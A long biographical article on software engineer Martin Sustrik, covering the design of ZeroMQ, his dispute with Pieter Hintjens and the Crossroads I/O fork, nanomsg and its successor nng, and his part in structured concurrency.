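# Martin Sustrik: from ZeroMQ and nanomsg to essays on coordination

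## What did Sustrik build in ZeroMQ, and why did it have no central server?

Martin Sustrik (also spelled Sústrik), a software engineer and essayist, was the architect and first lead developer of ZeroMQ, a library for sending messages between programs. The name is also written ØMQ or 0MQ, and the zero stands for "zero broker", meaning no central server. Work on ZeroMQ began in 2007, after Sustrik had worked on a messaging standard for banks. Sustrik led development until December 2011, then broke with the project and in 2012 began rewriting the same ideas in the C programming language. That rewrite became nanomsg. Sustrik later wrote libdill, a C library for running many tasks at once, and programmers credit Sustrik with the term "structured concurrency". Sustrik's blog, 250bpm, first covered network programming and later coordination and institutions. Many of its essays also appeared on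 LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning, coordination and AI.

### Messaging, brokers and AMQP

ZeroMQ is messaging middleware, which is software that carries messages between programs so that each program doesn't have to handle the network itself. Suppose a price from a stock exchange has to reach a risk calculator, an archive and a trader's screen. Without middleware, each program needs its own code to open connections, notice when they fail and work out who should get what. Middleware handles these tasks, so the sending program only has to hand over the message. Sustrik's chapter *ZeroMQ*, in the second volume of *The Architecture of Open Source Applications*, compares this to instant messaging for applications. However, messaging middleware has to be much faster, and it has to tolerate faults because there is no human at either end to step in when something goes wrong.

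In the mid-2000s, messaging systems usually had a broker, a central server through which all messages pass. Programs connect only to the broker, which routes each message and can hold messages for receivers that are slow or offline.

AMQP, the Advanced Message Queuing Protocol, is an open standard for business messaging that John O'Hara started at the bank JPMorgan in 2003. In late 2004 the bank called in iMatix, a small Belgian software firm run by Pieter Hintjens. In his memoir *Confessions of a Necromancer*, Hintjens (2016) recalls a target of 100,000 messages a second, when the bank's existing system managed 10,000 per server. The bank was also paying eight million pounds a year for a closed product it wanted to replace. iMatix drafted the protocol and wrote a broker for it, OpenAMQ. In this early AMQP, a sender passes its message to an "exchange" inside the broker. Rules called bindings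 connect the exchange to one or more queues, and receivers read from the queues.

Sustrik came to messaging through work on AMQP at iMatix. The version 0-9 specification, *Advanced Message Queuing Protocol* (Aiyagari, Arrot and colleagues, 2006), lists Sustrik among the technical contributors, along with Hintjens. Sustrik recalls spending several years on AMQP, writing a reference implementation and taking part in large projects that relied on messaging. Some programmers have called Sustrik a creator of AMQP, as García Sancio (2012) did in the mailing-list thread *Creator of ZeroMQ and AMQP comments on error handling*, but the specification only supports calling Sustrik a contributor.

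### Who made ZeroMQ, and where

The most exact record of ZeroMQ's origin is a grant that Hintjens (2016) signed in April 2016, as chief executive of iMatix, to allow the project to change its licence. The grant had to account for who owned the code. According to it, FastMQ Inc., a company in Slovakia, developed the original code from 2007 to 2009 and held the copyright in what its staff wrote. On 1 November 2009 iMatix exercised an option to acquire FastMQ and its assets, including ZeroMQ. The copyrights had moved to iMatix by 5 January 2010, and FastMQ later went into liquidation. Hintjens names no programmers in the grant, but in his ZeroMQ Guide he credits Sustrik with most of the core library's code.

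Accounts of who started the project differ. The biography on Hintjens's website says Hintjens founded ZeroMQ in 2007, and the speaker list in *AMQP in Action*, a set of 2009 conference slides by O'Hara, Hintjens and colleagues, names Hintjens as its creator. Sustrik also claims to have started it in 2007, in the 250bpm post *Why should I have written ZeroMQ in C, not C++ (part I)*. In a November 2015 post on 250bpm, Sustrik writes that Hintjens "invested in ZeroMQ in its early stages" and thanks Hintjens for leading its community. Hintjens's memoir describes earlier work that Sustrik does not mention, in which iMatix and the network equipment maker Cisco worked on an extension to AMQP for multicast (sending one message to many receivers at once). Hintjens writes that this extension eventually became the first version of ZeroMQ, though the later software was "a totally different beast".

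These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because one person can found a project by paying for it and another by designing and writing it. An option to buy FastMQ is the sort of thing an early investor would hold. None of these sources disputes who wrote most of the code. In *Porting libzmq to C++11*, a 2017 thread on the ZeroMQ developers' mailing list, a participant called Sustrik the original developer of libzmq, the core library.

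### The case against the broker

Sustrik gives two reasons for dropping the broker, and the first is speed. With a server in the middle, every message crosses the network twice, once from the sender to the broker and once from the broker to the receiver. That adds delay and uses capacity. Since all traffic goes through the broker, it eventually becomes the bottleneck, however fast the programs around it are.

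The other reason is control over the server. A broker works as long as one organisation runs everything. But when messages have to pass between companies, Sustrik observes, no company will cede control to another company's server, because of trade secrets and legal liability. So each company installs its own broker and pays programmers to write bridges to the others, which leaves a fragmented system with many bridges to maintain.

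Sustrik reasons that if no single authority can manage the whole flow of messages, each component must be able to have a different owner. In a broker-based system, an owner manages the server, so each component needs its own server. But a server that serves only one component has no reason to run as a separate program. If it runs in the same process as the component, it becomes a library, which is code that the component calls. Sustrik calls this design "smart endpoint, dumb network" because the programs at the two ends do the work and the network between them only carries data.

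Users also kept telling the developers how glad they were not to have to install a server, a benefit nobody had planned. Anyone can link a library into a program, but a broker needs an administrator, and in a large firm a programmer may have to negotiate with management and the operations team before running one.

The argument about control seems stronger than the one about speed, because faster hardware doesn't weaken it. Sustrik writes that the team had proved the brokerless design more efficient, but he gives no measurements in the chapter. In July 2008, the programmer Simon Willison (2008) noted ZeroMQ's claimed delay of 25 microseconds and throughput of 2.6 million messages a second. OpenAMQ, the broker from iMatix, handled 150,000 a second when it went live at JPMorgan. The tests were different, so the ratio means little, but ZeroMQ's higher figure is consistent with Sustrik's argument.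 The chapter also doesn't mention the drawback that, without a broker as a shared store, the sender has to hold or drop messages itself while the receiver is away.

### From exchanges to sockets

Early versions of ZeroMQ had no broker, but their interface was still built on exchanges and queues, two concepts from AMQP. A 2007 white paper was an attempt to reconcile AMQP with brokerless messaging. At the end of 2009 Sustrik rewrote the interface almost from scratch, modeling it on BSD sockets, the set of calls that programs have used to reach a network since 1983. A ZeroMQ socket looks much like an ordinary one, but it can communicate with many peers at once and it carries whole messages.

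The programmer also picks a messaging pattern for each socket. In publish/subscribe, one program sends messages to all subscribers. In request/reply, a program sends a request and waits for the reply. A pipeline distributes work among several programs. Sustrik kept the patterns strictly separate, so a publish/subscribe socket cannot communicate with a request/reply one. This let the developers add a new pattern, or abandon a failed one, without disturbing the rest. To show the benefit of built-in patterns, Sustrik writes the same small client twice. The AMQP version takes eleven statements and has to declare two exchanges, create and bind a queue, and set up an identifier to match the reply to the request. The ZeroMQ version takes four: open a request socket, connect, send and receive.

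Sustrik says that in about a year after the rewrite, the community grew tenfold and ZeroMQ gained some 20 bindings, the adapters that make a library usable from other programming languages. What the software did had basically not changed. Willison (2010) offers a little outside support for the explanation. He had trouble seeing how ZeroMQ differed from a broker such as RabbitMQ until the idea of a new kind of socket made it clear, and in September 2010 he wrote "I get ZeroMQ now".

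### Latency and throughput

The first users Sustrik had in mind were stock traders, so the early work focused almost entirely on speed. The team spent some weeks deciding what "speed" should mean before writing code. People measure messaging systems by latency, the time a message takes to get from one point to another, and throughput, the number of messages that pass in a given time. Sustrik uses an example to show that one is not the inverse of the other.

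Program A sends five messages to program B, and the whole test takes 6 seconds. The naive calculation gives a throughput of 5/6, or 0.83 messages a second, and a latency of 6/5, or 1.2 seconds. But the five messages actually take 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 seconds to arrive. A needs 2 seconds to send them all, and B needs 4 seconds to receive them. A timetable that fits these figures looks like this:

| Message | Leaves A | Reaches B | Latency |
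|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| 2 | 0.5 s | 3.0 s | 2.5 s |
| 3 | 1.0 s | 4.0 s | 3.0 s |
| 4 | 1.5 s | 5.0 s | 3.5 s |
| 5 | 2.0 s | 6.0 s | 4.0 s |

The average latency is 3 seconds, two and a half times the naive answer. Throughput is 2.5 messages a second at A (5/2) and 1.25 at B (5/4), not 0.83. (The chapter misprints 0.83 as 1.2 at one point.) Sustrik concludes that latency is defined only between two points, for a single message, while throughput is defined only at one point, for a set of messages. "The throughput of the system" therefore has no clear meaning until somebody says where to measure it.

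The two quantities are still related, and Sustrik refers readers to queueing theory for the formula. Little's law, the theory's simplest result, states that the average number of messages in transit equals the average rate multiplied by the average latency. It applies to this example, giving 5/6 messages per second × 3 seconds = 2.5 messages over the whole 6 seconds.

In the table, the delays grow because A sends a message every half second and B receives one every second. The messages pile up in between, and each waits half a second longer than the one before. ZeroMQ's batching rule deals with this situation.

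### When to batch

An outgoing message passes through the library, the operating system, the internet's TCP and IP protocols, and finally the network card. Each pass through these layers adds overhead, whatever the size of the message. Packing four messages together replaces four passes with one. Sustrik estimates that sending small messages in batches of hundreds can increase throughput by a factor of up to about a hundred.

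Batching can increase latency, though, because the first message has to wait for the others. TCP does its own batching with Nagle's algorithm, which briefly holds back outgoing data to merge it into one packet, and people who need low latency commonly switch it off. So there appears to be a trade-off between low latency and high throughput.

ZeroMQ avoids choosing between low latency and high throughput by adapting to the load. When messages arrive more slowly than the network stack can take them, it sends each one immediately, without batching. This uses somewhat more processor time, which is seldom a problem. When messages arrive faster than the stack can take them, they have to queue, and latency rises with or without batching. ZeroMQ then batches aggressively, since batching no longer adds latency. The higher throughput drains the queue, latency falls, and batching stops once the queue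 is empty. Sustrik adds that only the topmost layer should batch, because the layers below would then have nothing to merge and could only add delay.

The library uses the same technique internally. ZeroMQ runs background threads, streams of execution that can work in parallel, ideally one for each processor core. In earlier systems, the team had found that a multi-threaded version could run slower than a single-threaded one because its threads spent so much time waiting for each other's locks. ZeroMQ therefore keeps each internal object in one thread, and the threads communicate by passing events through queues. Even a queue without locks needs a fairly slow processor operation to hand an item over safely, so a thread collects, say, ten messages and hands them over in one operation.

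This design made shutdown difficult. Hundreds or thousands of objects, each in its own state, have to stop in a safe order while some are still starting up and others are already closing. Sustrik calls shutdown the most complex part of ZeroMQ and estimates that 30 to 50% of reported bugs were related to it.

### Should it have been in C?

Sustrik wrote ZeroMQ in C++, which extends the older and simpler language C with features such as objects (data bundled with the functions that work on it). In two 2012 posts on 250bpm, he called C++ a poor choice for ZeroMQ.

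The first post, from 10 May, is about errors. ZeroMQ was meant to be infrastructure that runs without a break, so it should never fail or behave in a way its programmers had not defined. In C, a function typically returns a code indicating whether it worked, and the caller checks the code on the next line. In C++, a function can instead "throw" an exception, which another function further up the chain of calls catches. Sustrik objects that a reader who sees the throw cannot tell where the error will end up. Each new kind of exception can surface in many places, and each of those places needs code to handle it.

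So Sustrik used C++ without exceptions. C++ runs a function called a constructor whenever a program creates an object, and because a constructor has no return value, it can report failure only by throwing an exception. Without exceptions, the programmer needs a separate `init` function, and the object is half-made between the two calls. An exception thrown by the clean-up function (the destructor) can crash the whole process, so the programmer also needs a separate `term` function, which adds a half-closed state. Every other function has to check which state the object is in, and when one class of objects inherits from another, the states multiply. In C, Sustrik counts two states, uninitialised memory and a working object.

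Amsterdam (2012), in *ZeroMQ's author on why exceptions are bad*, recommended the post to users of the Go language on the day it appeared. Other programmers disagreed with its argument. In a thread that García Sancio opened among users of the D language, Tobias Pankrath replied that return codes have the same problems as exceptions, and that a C++ programmer who avoids exceptions ends up with split initialisation just as in C, and so is no worse off than a C programmer. Jonathan M. Davis argued in the same thread that exceptions force programmers to deal with errors, whereas they can easily ignore an error code.

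Pankrath has a point. A C structure that has been allocated but not yet initialised is also half-made, and C programmers agree not to touch it. C++ programmers could likewise agree to keep their constructors empty, but Sustrik complains that in practice they don't. Davis could reply that C programmers often forget to check return codes. The two sides disagree about which rule programmers are more likely to break, and nobody in the exchange had data on that.

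*Why should I have written ZeroMQ in C, not C++ (part II)*, which Sustrik posted on 250bpm on 30 August, compares how C++ and C programs store lists in memory. If a C++ program stores a list of people as a list of pointers, using the standard library's `std::list`, it allocates memory twice for each person, once for the person's data and once for a helper object that points to the data and to the neighbouring helpers. A C programmer would put the links to the previous and next person inside the person's own record, which takes one allocation. This also makes removal faster. Given a person, the C program only has to join the two neighbours together, however long the list is. The C++ program has to search the list from the start, because the person's record does not contain the location of its helper, and the search takes time proportional to the list's length.

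Sustrik reports that creating and connecting a socket in ZeroMQ took dozens of memory allocations, compared with two in the C rewrite then under way. He worried that the allocations scattered data across memory, making the processor's cache less useful, but his post includes no timings to show how large this effect was. The time spent allocating did not matter much, because it fell outside the frequently used part of the code.

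C++ programmers answered quickly in a Hacker News thread opened by the user rumcajz (2012). One commenter said that the list should hold the person objects themselves instead of pointers to them, which removes the second allocation. Others recommended iterators, which mark a position in the list and so make the search unnecessary. Sustrik replied in notes added to the post that objects holding large buffers or open files cannot simply be copied into a list, and that an object in ten lists would need ten iterators passed around with it.

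The most useful answer came from the game programmer Patrick Wyatt, in *Avoiding game crashes related to linked lists*, on the blog Code of Honor. Wyatt agreed that `std::list` was a bad fit. Some servers for the game *Guild Wars* held 20,000 connections in one process, and removing one from such a list would mean scanning 10,000 entries on average. But Wyatt did not see this as a reason to leave C++, because the C-style list, with the links inside the record, works there too. Wyatt published a version in under 500 lines, in which a record removes itself from its lists when the program deletes it. The Boost collection of C++ libraries already had another version. This greatly weakens the second post's case for C, but Sustrik's narrower claim still holds. The person's record now contains list fields that have nothing to do with people, which object-oriented programmers are taught to avoid.

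In a reply also titled *Why should I have written ZeroMQ in C, not C++ (part II)*, Normand accepted the point about performance but rejected Sustrik's description of object orientation as mere "syntactic sugar" on procedural code. A participant in the forum thread *C vs C++, from the author of ZeroMQ* pointed out that C++'s abstractions can also make programs faster, citing its standard sorting function, which is faster than C's.

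ZeroMQ's core library stayed in C++. When someone on its mailing list proposed rewriting it in a newer version of the language in 2017, someone replied in the thread *Porting libzmq to C++11* with two links to Sustrik's posts. Sustrik had written the C version, nanomsg, long before then.

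## Why did Sustrik leave ZeroMQ, and what became of nanomsg?

By 2011, Sustrik decided what went into ZeroMQ's core library, while Hintjens ran the community and, through iMatix, owned the name. Edge's (2012) article for the Linux news site LWN, *ZeroMQ and Crossroads I/O*, calls Sustrik the project's de facto "benevolent dictator", the usual open-source term for a lead developer who has the last word. In a November 2013 comment on the article, Hintjens wrote that he had been the benevolent dictator of the community since the start. The two men came into conflict in December 2011 over who could publish a new version.

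### The 3.1 release

Earlier that year Hintjens (2011) had announced a first test version of ZeroMQ 3.0. He warned that it would break users' existing code and expected it to need about six months before it could replace version 2.1. By his later count, ZeroMQ had four incompatible versions in 2011: 2.x, 3.0, 4.0 and 3.1. Hintjens had spent a week in Seoul with Sustrik and Martin Lucina, a ZeroMQ developer since late 2009. They published 3.1, which he called a "cowboy release", while he was flying home.

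Hintjens based his objection on an agreement from the project's early days. iMatix had paid for the work and owned the name, and by 2011 it was his job to make the official releases. He told Edge that Sustrik and Lucina had ignored about a year of consensus and taken back control of stable releases on their own. Sustrik thought he was the maintainer of the core library. He told Edge that after the 3.1 beta, Hintjens sent him a private message forbidding him to use the ZeroMQ trademark. Around the same time, Hintjens proposed new rules for the core library that did not mention a sole maintainer. By his own account, he told Sustrik and Lucina to accept the rules or leave.

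Hintjens told Edge that another reason for the change was that Sustrik was "in danger of burning out". Ian Barber, another community member, wrote that Sustrik had become a bottleneck for improvements to the core and that people were pulling him in several directions at once.

Hintjens described 3.1 as buggy and incompatible, but it is hard to say how bad it was. In a Hacker News discussion in June 2012, a user complained that useful fixes in 3.0 had disappeared from 3.1. Sustrik replied that those fixes had changed the format of the data on the network, so 3.0 could no longer communicate with older versions. Removing them therefore undid some of the incompatibility that 3.0 had introduced. Hintjens's claim about bugs is better supported. When Sustrik and Lucina next published a version of the code, they listed fixes since 3.1 for two bugs that could lose data and a fault in the shutdown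 procedure, among others, though some of these bugs may have been older than 3.1.

### The trademark and the fork

Hintjens had written the trademark policy in May 2011 because Sustrik asked for one. Sustrik also suggested giving the trademarks to a foundation, such as the one that holds the trademark of the Debian operating system. Hintjens refused because the trademarks "represent non-trivial value to iMatix".

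Sustrik's case against iMatix's trademark policy started from a plan to turn ZeroMQ's protocols into internet standards through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes them. He estimated that attending its meetings cost each developer about $4,000 a year. Volunteers would not pay that, so companies would have to. But a company would only invest if it could sell a product under the familiar name, as Red Hat does with Red Hat Enterprise Linux, and under the policy nobody could sell a "Foobar Enterprise 0MQ". Sustrik also feared that a hostile owner might one day acquire the trademarks and could then change the policy to take control of related projects, including the bindings for some 30 programming languages.

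Readers of the article found gaps in its argument about money. One pointed out that Linux is also a trademark, but people use the name freely because its owner has a liberal policy. Another noted that IETF standards usually get a new name anyway when a company owns the old one. A third replied that Sustrik wanted the name for the software, not the protocol. Hintjens wrote in 2013 that nobody had ever asked to use the ZeroMQ trademarks in another product. That weakens Sustrik's case but doesn't disprove it, since a company that disliked the policy might have stayed away without asking. The fear of a hostile owner seems better founded. iMatix had obtained ZeroMQ by taking over FastMQ's assets, and a later buyer could have obtained the name from iMatix the same way.

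On 15 March 2012, Sustrik and Lucina announced a fork of ZeroMQ, a separate project that started from a copy of its code (*Crossroads I/O release 1.0.0*, 2012). ZeroMQ's licence, the LGPL, allowed this. They said that the trademark policy was too restrictive and that the community had adopted a "light review process" that they considered bad for technical quality. Three months later, on Hacker News, Sustrik named only the trademark and said that no technical matter was involved. Hintjens disagreed in 2013, writing that the fork was "simply over flatness of our playing field", by which he meant that Sustrik and Lucina wanted special rights over the code.

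These explanations are more compatible than either man acknowledged. The owner of the name decides which release counts as ZeroMQ. Hintjens openly described the trademark as the means of enforcing equal rights among contributors, so Sustrik could not keep both the name and his way of working.

The separation was fairly friendly, at least in public. Hintjens congratulated Sustrik and Lucina and told Edge that he wanted to see which way of running a project worked better. Sustrik remained benevolent dictator at Crossroads I/O. He held its trademark but let everyone use it for related products, and hoped to find a neutral owner for it by the end of 2012. The first release had a mode that imitated ZeroMQ 2.1.11, so existing programs could switch to Crossroads.

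Crossroads had reached version 1.2.0 by 13 June 2012, according to a manual page by Sustrik and Lucina. That same month Sustrik admitted on Hacker News that the code he had taken with him was hard to keep in his head, "which is pretty alarming given that I am the author", and he was already planning a major rewrite. In *zeromq vs crossroads i o*, a question on the forum Stack Overflow, the programmer Möllås asked whether to choose ZeroMQ or Crossroads. The answer was that Crossroads was "pretty dead" because Sustrik had started a new library in C.

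### Hintjens's contract for contributors

ZeroMQ's new policy of early 2012 became the basis for its *Collective Code Construction Contract (C4)*, a set of rules that any open-source project can adopt. Under revision 3 of C4, users may not ask for features. They describe a problem they have met and try to get others to agree that it exists and is worth solving. A contributor then copies the code, writes the smallest patch (a set of changes) that solves the problem, and submits it.

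A maintainer checks whether the patch is "correct", meaning that it compiles, passes the project's tests, follows its style and does no more than solve one agreed problem. It should also leave existing applications working, unless there is overriding agreement that breaking them is worthwhile. If the patch meets these conditions, the maintainer must merge it quickly, without judging its value. Anyone who thinks it was a mistake can write another patch to change or undo it. Maintainers may even merge incorrect patches, for example to end a pointless argument.

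Several other rules deal with the kind of trouble ZeroMQ had in 2011. Any maintainer can make a stable release, always from the main copy of the code. A new interface begins as a draft and cannot become stable until it has gone six months without changes. Contributors keep the copyright in their patches, and the licence must be share-alike, so people who distribute changed versions must do so on the same terms. In his 2013 book *ZeroMQ*, Hintjens argues that this makes it practically impossible for anyone, including iMatix, to buy up the copyrights and sell a closed version.

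But the playing field is less flat than Hintjens's phrase suggests. A project's founders choose and remove its maintainers and can ban people after a public discussion. ZeroMQ also had a trademark owner whose authority ranked above these rules.

C4 is based on a theory of innovation that Hintjens sets out in *Designing for Innovation*. He argues that the problems people could solve are endless and change with circumstances, and that people see accurately only the problems they are close to. Good solutions emerge when many people try things and discard what fails, and intelligence speeds this up but cannot replace it. If all this is true, a gifted architect with a veto does more harm than good, because he will reject solutions to problems he has never had. A bad patch does little harm by comparison, since someone it hurts will soon repair it.

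In the *Postface* to his ZeroMQ guide, Hintjens says that the 2012 policy ended the project's dependence on "a single prime author" and let in dozens of new contributors, though he gives no figures there. Barber had warned in 2012 that nobody had yet made a stable release under the new process. By November 2013 Hintjens could point to version 4, which he said had very few reported problems. That month he also interviewed Erik Hugne, an Ericsson engineer who had added support for TIPC, a protocol for communication within clusters of computers. Hugne's case supports Hintjens's account, because an outsider had solved his own problem and the project had accepted his solution, which is how C4 should work.

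### Sustrik's case for finishing

Sustrik answered on 250bpm in November 2015 and traced the disagreement to personality. Hintjens, an extrovert, treated a project as a social club whose members enjoy each other's company and eventually do some good work. Sustrik called himself "reclusive to the point of misanthropy" and thought of a project as craftsmanship. He also made an argument that doesn't depend on temperament.

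Sustrik observes that software is a technical object, which can be fast or slow, reliable or buggy, but that people can also turn it into a totem, something a group gathers around and draws its identity from. He thinks this is better than what happens in companies, where employees owe their loyalty to the firm and may add features nobody wants to win promotion. Members of an open-source community gain prestige by improving the code, so they take care of it. But they can never stop, because declaring the project finished would destroy the thing their standing depends on. They keep adding options, which defeats the Unix philosophy of small programs that each do one thing well.

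Sustrik offered two alternatives. The IETF gives each protocol to a short-lived working group with hard deadlines and keeps the wider community together through large conferences three times a year. Artists also form loose communities, where reputation comes from a series of finished works rather than a single never-ending one.

C4 offers some protection against unnecessary features by requiring every patch to solve a real problem. But Hintjens assumed that problems never run out, and under C4 a maintainer who considers the library complete has no right to refuse the next correct patch. Sustrik is right that such a project cannot finish, but it is less clear that a messaging library should. A working group can publish a specification and disband, but someone still has to adapt the programs that implement it to new operating systems and fix newly discovered bugs.

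### What nanomsg changed

Sustrik announced the first alpha of nanomsg on 20 August 2013, a day after its release, and warned people not to use it in production. Kupka (2013) quoted the announcement in an enthusiastic reply, *Re: nanomsg 0.1-alpha released*. The library used the permissive MIT licence, which lets a company change the code and sell the result as a closed product. This removed one obstacle to the commercial investment Sustrik had wanted for ZeroMQ, but it also gave up the protection Hintjens valued most.

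In a list of differences between nanomsg and ZeroMQ, written for the nanomsg website, Sustrik calls ZeroMQ's rule of one thread per object one of his "big architectural blunders". The rule works for the library's background threads, but some objects belong to a thread of the user's program, and if that thread spends an hour on something else, the object is stuck for an hour. As a result, ZeroMQ could not resend a lost request, and a client whose server had crashed could wait forever. In nanomsg, objects are not tied to threads, and the library resends requests itself. Sustrik also rebuilt the internals as state machines, in which each part moves between a fixed set of states by fixed rules. He hoped this would replace ZeroMQ's "incomprehensible" shutdown.

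Sustrik had described ZeroMQ's messaging patterns as strictly separate, but his list of nanomsg's differences from ZeroMQ includes full separation. Each pattern became its own protocol, with a written specification of its assumptions and guarantees. Sustrik called these scalability protocols. Request/reply, for example, assumes that the server keeps no memory of earlier requests, and guarantees that a request will eventually get an answer as long as the client stays alive. The guarantee depends on the assumption because the library can safely send the request to another server only if it doesn't matter which one answers. Sustrik also left out the general-purpose socket that ZeroMQ users relied on to build their own patterns.

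Brave New Geek's *A Look at Nanomsg and Scalability Protocols*, a blog post from 2014, describes the six protocols that nanomsg then had:

| Protocol | What it does |
|---|---|
| Pair | Two programs send messages to each other |
| Request/reply | A client sends a request and a server answers |
| Pipeline | One program distributes work to others, in one direction |
| Bus | Each member's messages go to every other member |
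| Publish/subscribe | Subscribers receive messages on the topics they choose |
| Survey | One program questions a whole group and collects answers until a deadline |

Bus and survey were new. Bus was meant for banks and trading firms, which often need every program to receive messages from every other. Brave New Geek used survey to find out which services were running on a network. A program sends a query at intervals and removes any service that stops responding from the list.

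ZeroMQ also had no formal way to add a transport, the lower-level protocol, such as TCP, that moves the data. Sustrik blamed this for the lack of any new transport since 2008. In nanomsg, he defined internal interfaces for adding both transports and messaging protocols.

He took this separation further at an IETF meeting in 2014, arguing in *Towards Transport-Agnostic Middleware* that application developers are badly placed to choose a transport. They may not know the customer's network or may sell to many customers with different networks, and the networks will change. But a developer's choice of messaging pattern already gives the system enough information to choose the transport. In publish/subscribe, reliable delivery is harmful because one slow or dead subscriber could hold up everyone, so a transport like UDP, which doesn't wait for lost data, is best. In request/reply, an overloaded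 server must be able to push back so that work goes to a less busy one, which favours TCP.

In his example, the developer's program names only a feed, "NYSE-stock-quotes", and its pattern. The network administrator then decides how to carry it, using the multicast protocol PGM on the local network and TCP over longer distances. Sending publish/subscribe traffic over TCP shows a limit to the argument, because the pattern indicates only a preference and somebody who knows the network still has to choose the transport.

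Sustrik hoped the IETF would standardise the scalability protocols, and he counted on several independent implementations to help. Programmers wrote some, including Garrett D'Amore's Go implementation, mangos. But the specifications remained nanomsg project documents, and D'Amore (2018) put "RFCs", the IETF's name for its published documents, in quotation marks when he described them in a slide presentation.

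### The postmortem

Sustrik moved on to other work, and D'Amore took over as maintainer. D'Amore later tried to introduce a code of conduct, met strong criticism and resigned. On 8 February 2016 Drew Crawford, a former contributor, published a postmortem of the project on the blog Sealed Abstract (2016). Crawford had rewritten about a third of nanomsg for a private version with several thousand customers, and had left in 2014 after those changes drew little interest from the project. He concedes in the essay that readers may take it for a "scorned contributor's" revenge.

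Crawford argues that the technical complaints about ZeroMQ did not require a new project, because anyone who disliked C++ or the threading model could have written another library that used ZeroMQ's network protocol. A complete break was justified only for people who disliked the protocol itself, as Crawford did, or how Hintjens ran ZeroMQ, as Crawford believes Sustrik did. People in nanomsg seldom discussed either reason. They agreed on what they opposed, and each assumed that the others wanted the same replacement.

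Nobody ever wrote down who was in charge of nanomsg. This hardly mattered while Sustrik was there, because he had made over a thousand commits (recorded changes) and everyone deferred to him. After he stepped back, the uncertainty became so bad that some contributors briefly forked the project to keep working. D'Amore then became benevolent dictator by agreement, but when a dispute arose over a code of conduct, he decided he lacked the authority to impose one.

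The design had a similar weakness. Request/reply rested on what Crawford calls "Sustrik's theorem", which Sustrik had stated once on the mailing list without defining its terms. When Crawford asked what "state" meant, the answer was "business state". Sustrik's list of differences does say that servers must be stateless, but he didn't explain the rule well enough for others to apply it to new cases. Contributors filled the gaps with their own ideas, and there were bugs that none of them could fix.

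Crawford's remedy is to attract new contributors at least as fast as existing ones leave, and to merge even a poor patch if refusing it would drive its author away. This is close to ZeroMQ's C4 process, although Crawford had joined nanomsg to escape ZeroMQ.

Crawford's postmortem declared nanomsg dead four months before version 1.0.0 came out in June, as users of the D language pointed out in the forum thread *D, ZeroMQ, Nanomsg* (2016). D'Amore had returned as benevolent dictator by 2018, and Crawford added a note that D'Amore disputes much of the essay. In his slides, D'Amore gives a simpler account, in which Sustrik lost interest and D'Amore took over, stepped away for a while and came back.

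Still, nanomsg had faltered whenever its one leader left. ZeroMQ lost Sustrik in 2012 and then Hintjens, who died in October 2016, as LWN reported in *Eulogy for Pieter Hintjens* (2017). The podcast Changelog names Doron Somech as Hintjens's successor, and the developers kept revising C4 until at least 2018. This is some evidence for Hintjens's claim about dependence on one author, but it is not conclusive. ZeroMQ already had many more users and contributors, and a large project can more easily survive a departure under any rules.

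### From nanomsg to nng

D'Amore (2017) agrees with Crawford that the code was difficult, and explains in *Rational* why he decided to rewrite nanomsg. The library contained dozens of state machines, many of which fed into one another. Even reading a single 32-bit number from the network took a state machine that collected the bytes one at a time, where most programmers would expect one line of code. Sustrik had chosen this design to make the library easier to understand, but D'Amore considers it one of the least approachable parts of nanomsg and calls it a "failed experiment".

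The pluggable transports also fell short. D'Amore wanted to add TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections, but nanomsg's internals required every connection to be a file descriptor, the number by which Unix programs refer to an open file or connection. The encryption library he wanted to use didn't work that way, and his first attempt failed. He also came to regret the imitation of BSD sockets. Most users came from C++, Java or Python and found that interface strange. It also reused socket numbers, so a thread that still held an old number could use an unrelated new socket by mistake.

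D'Amore named the replacement nng, for "nanomsg next generation". His first design imitated the structure of mangos, which relies on goroutines, the lightweight tasks built into Go. Because nng was written in C, he had to use operating system threads instead, and common systems failed at around 200 of them. He then modelled nng on a Windows mechanism in which the program starts an operation and a small pool of threads handles the results as they arrive. A Dutch-registered firm, Capitar IT Group BV, paid for a new transport, which D'Amore doubted he could have added easily to the old code. He was later uncertain whether this alone justified a rewrite. He kept the network protocols and provided a compatibility layer, so most nanomsg programs could switch without changes to their logic. He was unsure about calling it nanomsg 2.0, because Sustrik still held the trademark.

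The nanomsg project now describes the old library as in "sustaining" mode, with no new features and fixes only for severe bugs. The library is close to the finished state Sustrik argued for in 2015, but development stopped because D'Amore had moved to nng, and the library still had bugs. A list of issues that Ecosyste.ms collected in November 2024 includes a recent crash report and a small fix by D'Amore from earlier that year.

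## What is structured concurrency, and what was Sustrik's part in it?

The state machines that D'Amore called a "failed experiment" had come to bother Sustrik too. In January 2016, after nanomsg, he was writing posts on 250bpm about replacing them with coroutines. A coroutine is a function that can pause to let another run, then resume where it stopped. A server can give each connection its own coroutine, which reads a header, waits, reads a body and waits again, in code that a programmer can follow from top to bottom. It is easy to start thousands of tasks with coroutines, but harder to make sure they all end properly.

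### Tasks that outlive the code that started them

In Go, a programmer starts a task by writing `go` in front of a function call. The code that started the task carries on without waiting for it. Nothing connects the two afterwards, so the task may still be running long after the function that started it has returned.

Nathaniel Smith, who wrote the Python concurrency library Trio, explains the trouble this causes in *Notes on structured concurrency* (2018). A function might open a file, call a helper and close the file when the helper returns. If the helper has started a background task that is still reading the file, that task crashes, and nothing in the calling function shows why. To find out whether a function has really finished, a programmer has to read its source code and that of everything it calls.

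Errors also get lost. Normally an error in a function passes up to its caller, which can deal with it, but a background task has no caller waiting for it. Smith writes that unless the programmer handled such errors by hand, every mainstream framework he knew of dropped them or at best printed them on the console. Shutdown becomes unreliable too, because a program can't cleanly stop tasks it has lost track of.

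Smith compares the `go` statement to `goto`, an instruction in early programming languages that could jump to any other point in the program. In the late 1960s the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued against `goto`. In a language with `goto`, a reader could never treat a function as a black box that control enters at the top and leaves at the bottom. Later languages kept loops, conditions and function calls, which have that shape, and removed or restricted `goto`. Smith wants languages to do the same with `go`.

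Careful programmers can avoid these problems without a new construct. A Go user in *Discussion*, the Trio forum's thread on the essay, sketched a way to do so using one channel for errors and another for the stop signal, but found it "way complex to get it right".

### From a call stack to a call tree

Structured concurrency is the rule that a concurrent task must end before the part of the program that started it ends. As the libdill website puts it, if coroutine `foo` launches coroutine `bar`, then `bar` must finish before `foo` finishes. So when `foo` finishes, nothing it started is still running in the background.

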